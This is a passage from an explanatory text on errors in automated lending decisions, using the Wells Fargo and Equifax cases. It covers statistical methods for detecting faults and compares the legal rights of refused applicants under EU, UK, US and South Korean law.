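Even Wells Fargo's 2018 figures may have been too low. They imply about 325 affected homeowners whose homes the bank did not sell in foreclosure, while the plaintiffs' settlement filing in *Ryder v. Wells Fargo* (2021) counts about 1,830. The two counts may use different definitions.

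Accounts of the discovery also differ. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, a law firm's page, quotes the bank's filing, which attributes the discovery to an internal review of how the bank used the tool. The *Ryder* plaintiffs say the bank found the error in 2013, partly fixed it in 2015, and left a related error running until 2018. The end dates in the bank's two disclosures, October 2015 and April 2018, fit that timeline. If the plaintiffs are right, the bank took three years to find the error and another five to end it.

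By the bank's own count, it wrongly denied only about two modifications a week. Repayment records couldn't have exposed these errors, because denying a modification makes foreclosure more likely, and foreclosure looks like the expected outcome for a borrower who didn't qualify.

### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

The Equifax error was much shorter but affected far more people. Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. Some of the inputs depend on the date, such as how many times someone applied for credit in the past month. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), after Equifax changed its code on 17 March 2022, it calculated some of these inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found that Equifax had let "test code" into its live system.

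The error lasted until 8 April. Over 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) reported that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that moved by 25 points or more, which probably includes scores that rose. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting the findings.

Equifax discovered the error itself in March 2022, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). An industry source cited in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) said the first notices to lenders went out about a week before 27 May, roughly six weeks after the fix. By then many of the borrowers had signed their loans.

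Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that lowered borrowers' interest rates to match their correct scores, and dozens of lenders and insurers did so. Fannie Mae, which had bought some of the affected mortgages, used corrected scores to recalculate its own pricing. But in *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), it told lenders they didn't have to underwrite the loans again, or reassess the decision in quality control if the score was the only discrepancy. These remedies applied to loans that had been made, so they didn't help applicants who had been refused because of a wrong score.

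In August 2026, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, while denying wrongdoing. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the class may include about 4 million people and that a judge will consider final approval in January 2027.

The CFPB's 2025 order describes a second coding error, from March 2022, that duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code within weeks but was still removing duplicates in November. During that work, its staff came across another 10,000 system-generated duplicates going back to January 2020.

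### Whether reviewing exceptions would have caught them

Reviewers who read only the exceptions would probably have missed both errors. For example, the Equifax error could take 25 points off the scores of three applicants at the bank described earlier, which approves at 620 and refuses below 580.

| Correct score | Score the bank received | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 675 | Software approves the loan, perhaps at a higher interest rate |
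| 635 | 610 | The file goes to an underwriter instead of straight through |
| 595 | 570 | Software refuses the applicant, who should have reached an underwriter |

An underwriter sees only the applicant with a score of 610. The credit report is correct, so the underwriter may notice that it looks better than the score, approve the loan and move on. One such override means little, but a bank that recorded the reason for each override and counted them by week might have noticed a cluster starting in mid-March.

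At Wells Fargo, the software's refusals weren't exceptions, so a policy of reviewing exceptions wouldn't have covered them. Having a person review every refusal might not have helped either if that person only checked that the software had run properly. Comparing the fee in the software with the fee on the homeowner's account would have revealed the error because, according to HousingWire, the bank never charged borrowers the fees in question.

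### Reading a random sample

The most direct way to find errors in unread loans is to read some of them. Suppose that 0.5% of the 6,000 automatic approvals, or 30 loans, contain a fault. If the bank picks n files at random, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is about

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

At fifteen minutes a file, the sums are:

| Files read | Hours | Faulty files in the sample, on average | Chance of at least one |
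|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.5 | About 40% |
| 300 | 75 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 600 | 150 | 3 | 95% |

The reviewer also has to recognize the fault. If reviewers spot only 70% of the faulty files they open, the chance of catching at least one in 600 files falls from 95% to 88%. Research on airport screening suggests that people tend to miss faults this rare.

A bank can spread the work out by reading 100 files a month, which also gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty loan within six months. By then it will have made 180 faulty loans. Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 600 files, the true error rate could still be about 0.5%, the rate assumed here.

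A sample of this size also gives a poor estimate of the damage. Three faulty files in 600 could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 1.5%, or 6 to 90 loans a month. Once someone has found the cause, it is better to correct the software and run every past file through it again. Equifax did this in 2022, and its *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses the results to define the class as people for whom the score or data sent to a lender differed from a simulated version with the error removed.

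### Samples chosen by risk

A bank can find faults by reading fewer files if it has some idea which loans are likely to have them. Suppose 15 of the 30 faulty loans are among 600 files that share a warning sign, such as an income figure from a scanned payslip that no other source confirms. The fault rate in that group is 2.5%, so reading 100 of its files gives a 92% chance of finding at least one faulty loan, compared with 40% for 100 files drawn from all the loans.

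But choosing files by risk finds only the kinds of faults that someone has thought of. Nobody had a reason to suspect the date in Equifax's code, and a careful forger will avoid known warning signs. A sample chosen by risk also can't show how common faults are overall, because a rate of 2.5% among suspicious files may not hold for the other 5,400.

Fannie Mae requires both random and targeted reviews from lenders that sell it mortgages. Under its *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), a lender must select closed loans for review at least monthly and finish each review cycle within 90 days of the month when it paid out or bought the loans. The random selection must be either 10% of the month's loans or a statistical sample, and the lender must review the full file for each loan in it. The lender must also review loans it considers more prone to error or fraud.

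For a lender making 6,000 mortgages a month, the 10% option means 600 files and the 95% chance in the table above. The statistical option can be much smaller. It requires 95% confidence and 2% precision, meaning that in 19 samples out of 20 the measured defect rate should be within two points of the true one. If the lender expects defects in 5% of loans and measures them over six months, it needs about

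1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456 files,

or 76 a month. That gives only a 32% chance of including one of the 30 faulty loans in a given month, and 90% over the six months. The standard suits common defects, such as missing documents, better than a rare software fault.

Fannie Mae relaxed several of these rules in April 2026 in response to feedback from lenders, and the new version became mandatory for reviews from July. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026), lenders no longer have to check at least 10% of loans before paying them out. When they review a loan chosen for its risk, they no longer have to verify the borrower's details again. They also don't have to reverify income data that came automatically from an approved vendor, and their written plans for fixing problems no longer have to name the root cause.

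The changes save work on data that is usually right. But one error in a vendor's automatic feed can reach thousands of files, as the Equifax case showed, and when a software fault repeats, its root cause is the most useful thing a reviewer can find. The rules also apply only to mortgages that lenders made, so they don't require anyone to sample refused applications.

### Waiting for defaults

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. The bank groups loans by the month it made them and checks each group at the same age. If 1% of loans are normally two months behind on payments by their sixth month, the bank expects 60 from a group of 6,000. Ninety would be a clear warning, long before most of the defaults occur.

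This method finds broad problems, such as a model that underestimates risk for everyone, but it can miss small ones. Suppose a third of the 30 faulty loans default, although a 4% default probability predicts only about one default among them. That adds about nine defaults to the 240 the bank expects, and chance alone commonly moves the total by 15 in either direction. If all 30 came from a group of 150 borrowers whose employer uses an unusual payslip, the bank would expect six defaults in the group and see about 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The bank would have to think of grouping the loans that way, and it has more ways to group them if it stores which version of the software read each document and where each figure came from.

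Loans that go bad almost at once deserve a separate look. Illness, divorce and layoffs take time to affect a borrower, so someone who misses the first or second payment may never have had the income on the form. Fannie Mae requires lenders to target these early payment defaults, among other loans. If 18 of the 6,000 borrowers stop paying within three months, an underwriter can read all 18 files in four and a half hours. This method is good at finding forged documents and false identities, but it won't find a borrower who makes every payment and is charged too much interest because of a wrong score.

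### Checks that don't wait for defaults

A drift check compares this month's applications with those the bank used to build its model. One common measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into score bands, takes each band's share now (a) and its share when the bank built the model (b), and adds up

(a − b) × ln(a ÷ b)

over all the bands. If four bands that each held 25% of applicants now hold 30%, 27%, 23% and 20%, the index is 0.023. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable.

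A drift check on scores wouldn't have helped most lenders detect the Equifax error. According to National Mortgage Professional's source, Equifax reported that about 88% of mortgage scores were unaffected, less than 9% moved by up to 10 points, less than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and less than 1% by more than 20. Even if every change had been downward, the average would have dropped by only about 1.2 points. If scores vary by about 80 points from person to person, the averages of two groups of 10,000 scores differ by about 1.1 points through chance alone.

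Comparing two scores for the same person is far more sensitive. Many lenders get scores from more than one bureau, and subtracting one score from the other cancels out most of the differences between people. If the gap between the two scores varies by 25 points from person to person, a 1.2-point shift in the average gap is more than three times what chance would usually produce across 10,000 applicants. A lender that tracked this gap could have seen within weeks that something had changed at Equifax, though it would still have needed Equifax to explain why.

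Running a second model in parallel uses the same idea. Both models score every application, but only one makes the decisions, and a person reviews the files where the scores differ widely. If that happens on 2% of the 6,000 approvals, reviewing them takes 30 hours a month. The second model has to read the documents independently.

For errors that start with a code change, a cheaper safeguard is to keep a few hundred test files with known correct scores and run them through the live system after each change. The test has to use the live system because Equifax's mistake was in the software it released. It also has to cover different dates, or a system date that has stopped advancing could go unnoticed.

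Finally, the bank can send some ordinary applications to underwriters at random before it pays out the loan. The 150 files a month suggested earlier to keep underwriters in practice have a 53% chance of including at least one of the 30 faulty approvals. Reading them before payment costs the same as reading them afterwards, and the underwriter can still phone the employer and stop the loan.

### Finding wrongful refusals

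Reading a random sample of refusals can also find some wrongful ones. If 25 of the 2,500 automatic refusals rest on wrong data, such as a court judgment against someone with the same name, an underwriter who reads 100 at random has about a 63% chance of opening at least one of the 25.

Applicants can also report errors, but a complaint is useful only if someone reads it. According to the CFPB's order, Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month. It typically reduced each dispute to one or two numeric codes with limited extra text, sent these to the company that had supplied the data, and in the vast majority of cases accepted the reply without review. It also had no process for considering whether a particular supplier's data was generally unreliable. A bank can do better by counting complaints by cause. For example, ten complaints in a month about the same employer's payslips suggest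 a software error, even if each looks minor.

Finding people whom the model misjudged on correct data is harder. Banks use reject inference, which guesses how refused applicants would have repaid. In one common version:

1. The bank takes a band of scores just below the cut-off, in which it refused 1,000 people and approved a few through overrides. Suppose 12% of those few defaulted.
2. An analyst assumes that the refused applicants were riskier than the approved ones, say by half, which gives 18%.
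3. The analyst labels 180 of the 1,000 as defaults and 820 as repaid, adds them to the real data, and builds the new model on all of it.

The new model will keep refusing this band for the caretaker's loan, which breaks even at 10%. If the analyst had assumed the refused applicants were a fifth less risky, the rate would have been 9.6% and the new model would have approved them. The result depends on the multiplier, which the bank has no repayment data to check. It's probably above 1, since underwriters try to pick the better applicants, but that doesn't show whether it is 1.1 or 2.

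Another version gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. If the bank approved one in ten applicants of a certain type, each approved applicant counts ten times. This goes wrong if underwriters chose that one in ten for a reason that isn't in the data. A bank can also look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These records show actual repayment, but they leave out people whom every lender refused, and someone may repay a credit card differently from a van loan.

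The only direct test is to approve a random sample of applicants whom the software would refuse. On the earlier figures, the bank would lose an average of $1,200 on each loan to the 2,500 refused applicants, so approving 100 of them would cost about $120,000. Testing applicants near the cut-off is much cheaper. Those with a default probability of 12% cost the bank an average of $120 each, so 400 such loans would cost about $48,000 and show the true default rate to within about three percentage points. If only 20 of the 400 defaulted, the bank would know that it had been turning away profitable customers.

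Testing refusals by approving some of those applicants anyway can harm borrowers. Some will default, and they may lose the van or have a damaged credit record for years. They probably won't know that they were part of an experiment. But a bank that never tests its refusals may keep turning away a whole type of applicant because of a guess. The case for testing is strongest near the cut-off, where the bank's decision is least certain to be right. The bank should leave out anyone whose income plainly can't cover the payments, and it could reduce the harm to borrowers by waiving late fees and not reporting defaults to the credit bureaus. Refusing good applicants at random would hurt them without producing any repayment data.

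### Reviewers' decisions as training data

Every file an underwriter reads can help improve the next model, depending on what the bank records. Corrections of fact are the safest data to use. If a reviewer changes the caretaker's income from $9,200 to $2,900, anyone can check the change against the payslip, and the bank can use both figures to train the software that reads documents.

Training a model on underwriters' decisions is riskier than training it on loan outcomes. Suppose underwriters refuse 30% of applicants who have recently moved house and 15% of everyone else, although both groups default at the same rate. A model trained on these decisions will treat a recent move as a warning sign. If underwriters then see the model's recommendations and mostly agree with them, the next round of data will seem to confirm the pattern. Massachusetts alleged something close to this about the lender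 Earnest.

Training the model on repayment instead avoids that problem, but the model can then underestimate risk because the underwriters screened out many of the bad loans. Suppose 1,000 recent movers apply and 120 of them would default. The underwriters phone each applicant's employer and approve the 600 with secure jobs, of whom 30, or 5%, default. The phone calls aren't in the data, so the new model learns that recent movers default at 5% and approves all 1,000 without a call. Because 12% of them default, the bank loses an average of $120 a loan instead of making the $300 it expected.

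Lenders can fix this by recording the result of the call as a data field, as suggested earlier for notes about family support. Keeping the underwriter's decision, the reason for it and the repayment record as separate fields also helps, as does testing the new model on the randomly approved applicants before using it.

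## What the law gives an applicant when software decides

Applicants who spot a mistake in their file can get it fixed only if they learn why the software refused them and can reach someone with the power to change the decision. Some countries put more weight on explaining the refusal, while others put more on giving applicants access to a person who can change it.

The woman whose namesake has a court judgment makes a useful test. Suppose she applies for a van loan of 8,000 at a bank that approves at 620 and refuses below 580, and the other woman's judgment drags her score down from 640 to 560. The bank could refuse her in three ways:

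1. Software refuses her and nobody looks at the file.
2. Software recommends a refusal, and an underwriter signs it in twenty seconds.
3. Software refuses her, she objects, and an underwriter looks up the court record and decides again.

The second way is tempting for a bank because signing all 2,500 refusals in the example month would take about 14 hours, while reading them would take 625. If a signature were enough to make a decision count as human, a bank could avoid the rules on automated decisions with about two days' work a month.

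### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right covers decisions made by a fixed policy rule, such as one that rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, as well as those made by a machine-learning model.

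Software may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let applicants give their own view, contest the decision, and get a person to intervene.

Most lenders would prefer to rely on the contract exception, but it applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Banks decided loans by hand for centuries, so it is hard to argue that no contract is possible without software. The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that an automated decision isn't necessary if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. They accepted that a very large number of applications can make automation necessary, and gave the example of a popular job vacancy.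 Lenders can also rely on consent, but a bank that offers no other way to apply will struggle to show that applicants gave it freely.

Under the same guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

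### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, which raises the question of whether the lender or the bureau made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit bureau involved.

A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

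The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that calculating an applicant's probability of repayment is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit bureau would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the lender, which would have to, usually wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

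The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if the applicant never invokes the right, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) explains. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal, whether one of the exceptions covered it, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for that exception.

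The judgment doesn't define "draws strongly". A lender that refuses everyone below a bureau score of 580 clearly draws strongly on the score. A lender that feeds the score into its own model with fifty other facts may not, but then its own model makes the decision, and Article 22 applies to the lender instead of the bureau. Applications referred to an underwriter are harder to classify. At the example bank, underwriters went against the software on 480 of the 1,500 files they read, so it would be hard to argue that the score alone settled those applications. If they had gone against it on only five, an applicant could make that argument much more convincingly.

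### What counts as an explanation

The Irish law firm Arthur Cox points out that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a person may find out about an automated decision. The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

According to the CJEU, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing too weak. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to explain the logic of the assessment. The customer then had to ask the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, and the dispute over what the agency still had to explain went to the CJEU.

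The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either to challenge the result. One acceptable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

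Such an explanation could tell the woman with the namesake in one sentence that her score was 560 because of a court judgment and would have been 640 without it. She would see the mistake immediately. It works less well when several things count against an applicant. Suppose the roofer would have been approved with €300 more in monthly income, one fewer credit card, or a five-year loan instead of a six-year one. All three statements are true, and the lender can choose which to disclose. The roofer may need to know all of them to find the one that rests on bad data.

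The GDPR normally allows a month to answer such a request, so the explanation may arrive after someone else has bought the van.

### Fines for refusals that nobody explained

German authorities have fined lenders for not explaining automated refusals to applicants. In 2023, the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over an online credit card application. The bank's software had refused the card even though the customer had a good SCHUFA credit score and a regular high income. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about scoring and wouldn't explain why it considered this applicant a poor risk. The authority found that the customer couldn't meaningfully contest the refusal without knowing which data it was based on.

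The Hamburg authority imposed a larger fine of €492,000 in 2025 on a financial company whose software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit records. The company didn't answer properly when the customers asked for reasons. Both companies cooperated with the authorities and changed their procedures, and the Hamburg authority reduced its fine as a result.

Both authorities punished the failure to explain a refusal, and neither objected to software making the decision. The applicants in both cases had strong records, which gave them good reason to think something was wrong. An applicant with an average record whom the software misjudged just as badly would be less likely to complain.

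An earlier Finnish case shows that an explanation can reveal discrimination that an applicant could not detect from the refusal alone. In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to change its scoring or face a fine of €100,000. The lender had refused a man credit for an online purchase, using statistics on sex, age, first language and place of residence without looking at his own income or repayment record. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

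The Berlin fine equals the cost of 7,500 reviews at the earlier figure of 40 each. Fines of this size are therefore a modest incentive for a large lender, though the GDPR allows penalties of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Article 22 would become a list of the conditions under which software may decide alone, and a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

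The second change matters more to banks because it removes the problem with "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Addleshaw Goddard. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to replacing a prohibition that has limited exceptions.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, restored most of the old wording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a text that seemed to drop the Commission's change. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again begins with a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision and keeps the right to human intervention. But its preamble accepts the Commission's main point, that a lender may use software even when a person could have decided. If that passage survives, lenders will get much of what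 the Commission offered them, even though the wording sounds more protective. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, left both passages unchanged.

A less noticed amendment affects applicants' access to explanations. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who use their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have used that to refuse an applicant who wanted to know why their loan was denied so they could dispute the decision. The May draft instead requires the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention". In June, member states were still discussing whether reasonable grounds to suspect one should be enough.

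The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### The right to a human review of consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) avoids the argument over what "solely" means. Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it also covers an underwriter who works from a score. Consumers can then ask the lender for three things:

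- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to give their own view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay, disclose that the assessment used automated processing, and inform them of the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Knowing this may lead some applicants to ask for a review or contest the decision when they would otherwise assume that the bank was right.

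The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including the van loan, but not mortgages. The older Mortgage Credit Directive requires lenders to tell a refused applicant that the decision was automated, but gives no right to a review, so someone refused a mortgage has to rely on Article 22.

Member states had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. France passed its law by ordinance in September 2025, and Italy by legislative decree around the end of that year. Germany was still working on its bill when the 2025 deadline passed. These national laws matter because EU directives bind governments, so a consumer can't rely on the directive directly against a private bank if their member state hasn't implemented it.

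Article 18 doesn't say how good the review must be, so rereading the same credit report may satisfy the wording. The lender can also still refuse the loan after the review.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. A model that flags a stolen identity and a model that scores the same application can therefore fall under different rules. It is also debatable whether a traditional scorecard that only adds up points is an AI system.

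Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, a lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that it uses the system. Article 27 requires the lender to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

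A bank could meet these requirements without having a person read each application, provided that trained staff monitor the system and can intervene. The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it seems, since a warning made little difference to the professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions signed by a person, because it isn't limited to those made solely by software. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so the directive's explanation may largely replace it for consumer loans, and its main use could be in mortgage lending.

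Lenders have more time to prepare than they expected. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, changed the timetable. Leaseurope (2026), which represents leasing companies, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone systems. The right to an explanation is arguably not delayed, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main duties on high-risk systems. But it covers only high-risk systems, and few lenders are likely to act on it before the other rules apply.

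Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help lenders test whether their models disadvantage an ethnic group, which is difficult if they hold no data on ethnicity.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. For most personal data, lenders no longer need one of the three exceptions to let software decide alone, but they must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain tightly restricted.

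Unlike the EU's text, the Act also defines when a decision is solely automated. The rules cover a decision if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to predict something about a person. The government can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

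Under the test, what the reviewer does matters more than the formal sign-off. A credit score is a clear case of profiling, and an underwriter who signs a refusal because the score is 560 adds nothing to that profile, whereas one who phones the roofer about next summer's contracts does. A bank that wants to prove meaningful involvement will need records like those discussed earlier, such as which documents the reviewer opened and how often reviews changed the result.

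For an ordinary loan, UK and EU law differ less in practice than the change in principle suggests. In both, the woman with the namesake can have a person reconsider the software's refusal. The difference is that a British lender doesn't first have to justify its use of software as necessary.

### Specific reasons in the United States

US federal law entitles applicants to reasons for a refusal but not to a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Citing only the lender's internal policies or a failure to reach the required score is not enough.

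The official commentary on Regulation B covers loan applications that both software and people review. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the lender's stated reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score was good enough but an underwriter refused the loan, the reasons must come from what the underwriter considered. If a policy rule refused the application automatically, the lender must name what triggered the rule, such as a bankruptcy. The commentary also warns that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

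These reasons can be uninformative, because a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", although "too short a period of residence" would be more useful. The Austrian customer was entitled to considerably more, but the American applicant gets reasons, or an offer of them, without having to know about any right.

The CFPB applied the duty to software in two circulars. In May 2022, it said that a lender can't use a model, however complex, if the lender can't identify the specific reasons for its refusals. In September 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item from the bureau's sample list of reasons when that item doesn't reflect what the model used. For instance, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

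Circulars are guidance and don't bind lenders. The bureau also relies on guidance much less than it did, and withdrew 67 documents at once in May 2025, so it may not press these points today. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The April 2026 amendments removed liability for unintended unequal effects but left this duty in place, and applicants can sue over it. State authorities can act too. The Massachusetts attorney general's allegations against Earnest included giving inaccurate reasons for refusal.

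A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct errors in bureau data. When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it. The woman with the namesake could find the judgment this way. The bureau must investigate her dispute, but the bank doesn't have to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again.

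### South Korea's rules

Since 2020, South Korea's Credit Information Act has let people ask whether a lender or credit bureau assessed them automatically, what the result was, and which main criteria and data it used. They can also submit information in their favor, and ask for wrong data to be corrected and the result recalculated. The right to correction suits the woman with the namesake better than most of the European rights do, because it addresses the faulty input.

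Since March 2024, the Personal Information Protection Act has added a general right to demand an explanation of decisions made entirely by automated systems, and to refuse those that seriously affect the person. The right to refuse doesn't apply if the decision rests on consent, a legal provision or a contract, so loan applicants often won't have it. They can still give their view and ask the lender to take it into account.

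The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also names loan screening as a high-impact use of AI and requires human oversight and explanations for such uses. The government said it would not impose fines under the Act for at least the first year.

### Three refusals under six sets of rules

The table applies these rules to the woman's van loan. The middle column assumes that the underwriter looked at nothing but the score.

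| Rules | Software refuses, nobody looks | Underwriter signs in twenty seconds | Underwriter reconsiders on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Lawful only under an exception | Treated like the first case | Provides the required intervention |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lawful; the bank must tell her about the right to a review | Same duties | Provides the required review |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Lawful if trained staff oversee the system | Lawful, but a poor sign for oversight | Not required by the Act |
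| UK | Lawful with safeguards | Probably treated like the first case | Provides the required safeguard |
| US | Lawful if the bank gives specific reasons | Same duty; the reasons must come from the score | No federal right to it |
| South Korea | Lawful; she can ask for an explanation and a recalculation | Depends on whether the underwriter had any real influence | Goes a little beyond the basic duties |

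The exception model can work under all six, since none of them bans fully automated refusals outright. Having an employee sign off on a refusal after twenty seconds gains the bank almost nothing, because in the EU and the UK it doesn't make the refusal a human decision, and in the US the bank must give the applicant the same reasons either way.

Twenty seconds isn't a legal minimum, though. An underwriter can properly check whether an application breaks a simple rule, such as a minimum age, in less time. In the woman's case, the only clue might be a date of birth on the court record that doesn't match the one on her form. An underwriter who never opens that record will miss the mismatch, however long they look at the score.

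A referral can also take away an applicant's right to contest a refusal under Article 22, which she would keep if the software refused her outright. Suppose the woman scores 600, the bank refers her file, and an underwriter reads it carefully and still refuses her because of the judgment. She can't contest the refusal under Article 22 because a person made the decision, though she can still demand that the bank and the bureau correct inaccurate data about her. The Consumer Credit Directive closes most of this gap, because the underwriter's assessment involved a score.

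Whether reasons or a reviewer would help an applicant more depends on what went wrong. The woman mainly needs to learn that she was refused because of a court judgment, and she could learn that from a short American notice. The roofer already knows that his income is irregular, so a notice giving that reason won't help him, but half an hour with an underwriter who can look at next summer's contracts might.

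The directive requires lenders to tell every refused consumer about the review, which could lead more people to request one. If one in five of the 2,500 refused applicants asked, the bank would have 500 reviews a month, or 125 hours of work. Suppose that 25 of the refusals rest on wrong data, as in the earlier example, and half of those applicants are among the 500. Only about one review in 40 would then involve a factual error. A reviewer searching unaided could miss errors that rare, but here the applicant can point to the mistake.

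## Who answers for an automated loan decision

An applicant who can point to a mistake may get the decision changed, but that doesn't settle who should have prevented it. The bank answers to customers and supervisors for every decision, whether software or a person made it. Several people inside the bank each control one part of the system, and a single bad loan can involve all of them.

### Two bad loans

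In one example, a caretaker's monthly income of $2,900 was entered as $9,200. Software approved the van loan, nobody read the file, and the caretaker defaulted after a year.

The roofer's file did reach a person, because the software put the probability of default at 12%, just over the 10% cut-off. The underwriter had 40 files to review that day, which would take ten hours at fifteen minutes each, and approved the loan without opening the tax returns. The returns showed that the roofer had earned almost nothing for two winters, and this loan also ended in default.

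| Role | Caretaker's loan, which nobody read | Roofer's loan, which an underwriter approved |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the scoring model | Little, if the score was right for someone who earns $9,200 | Whether the model could have used a full year's income |
| Validator, who checks the model independently | Whether anyone tested the document software and the model together | Whether anyone measured if reviews improve on the score |
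| Business owner, who set the cut-off and referral rules | Lending on an income figure from a single document | Sending underwriters more files than they could read |
| Underwriter | Nothing | Not opening the tax returns |
| Vendor of the document software | The misreading | Nothing, if it read the papers correctly |
| Senior managers | How quickly the bank looked for similar errors | Staffing, and any pay tied to volume |
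| Board | How much lending it allowed to go unread | Whether it asked for evidence that review works |

A default alone doesn't prove that any of them made a mistake, since about 240 of the 6,000 automatic approvals default even when everything works. But the caretaker's file does contain a definite error. The business owner probably bears the most responsibility for it. The vendor's software misread the payslip, but someone at the bank decided that one reading of one payslip was enough.

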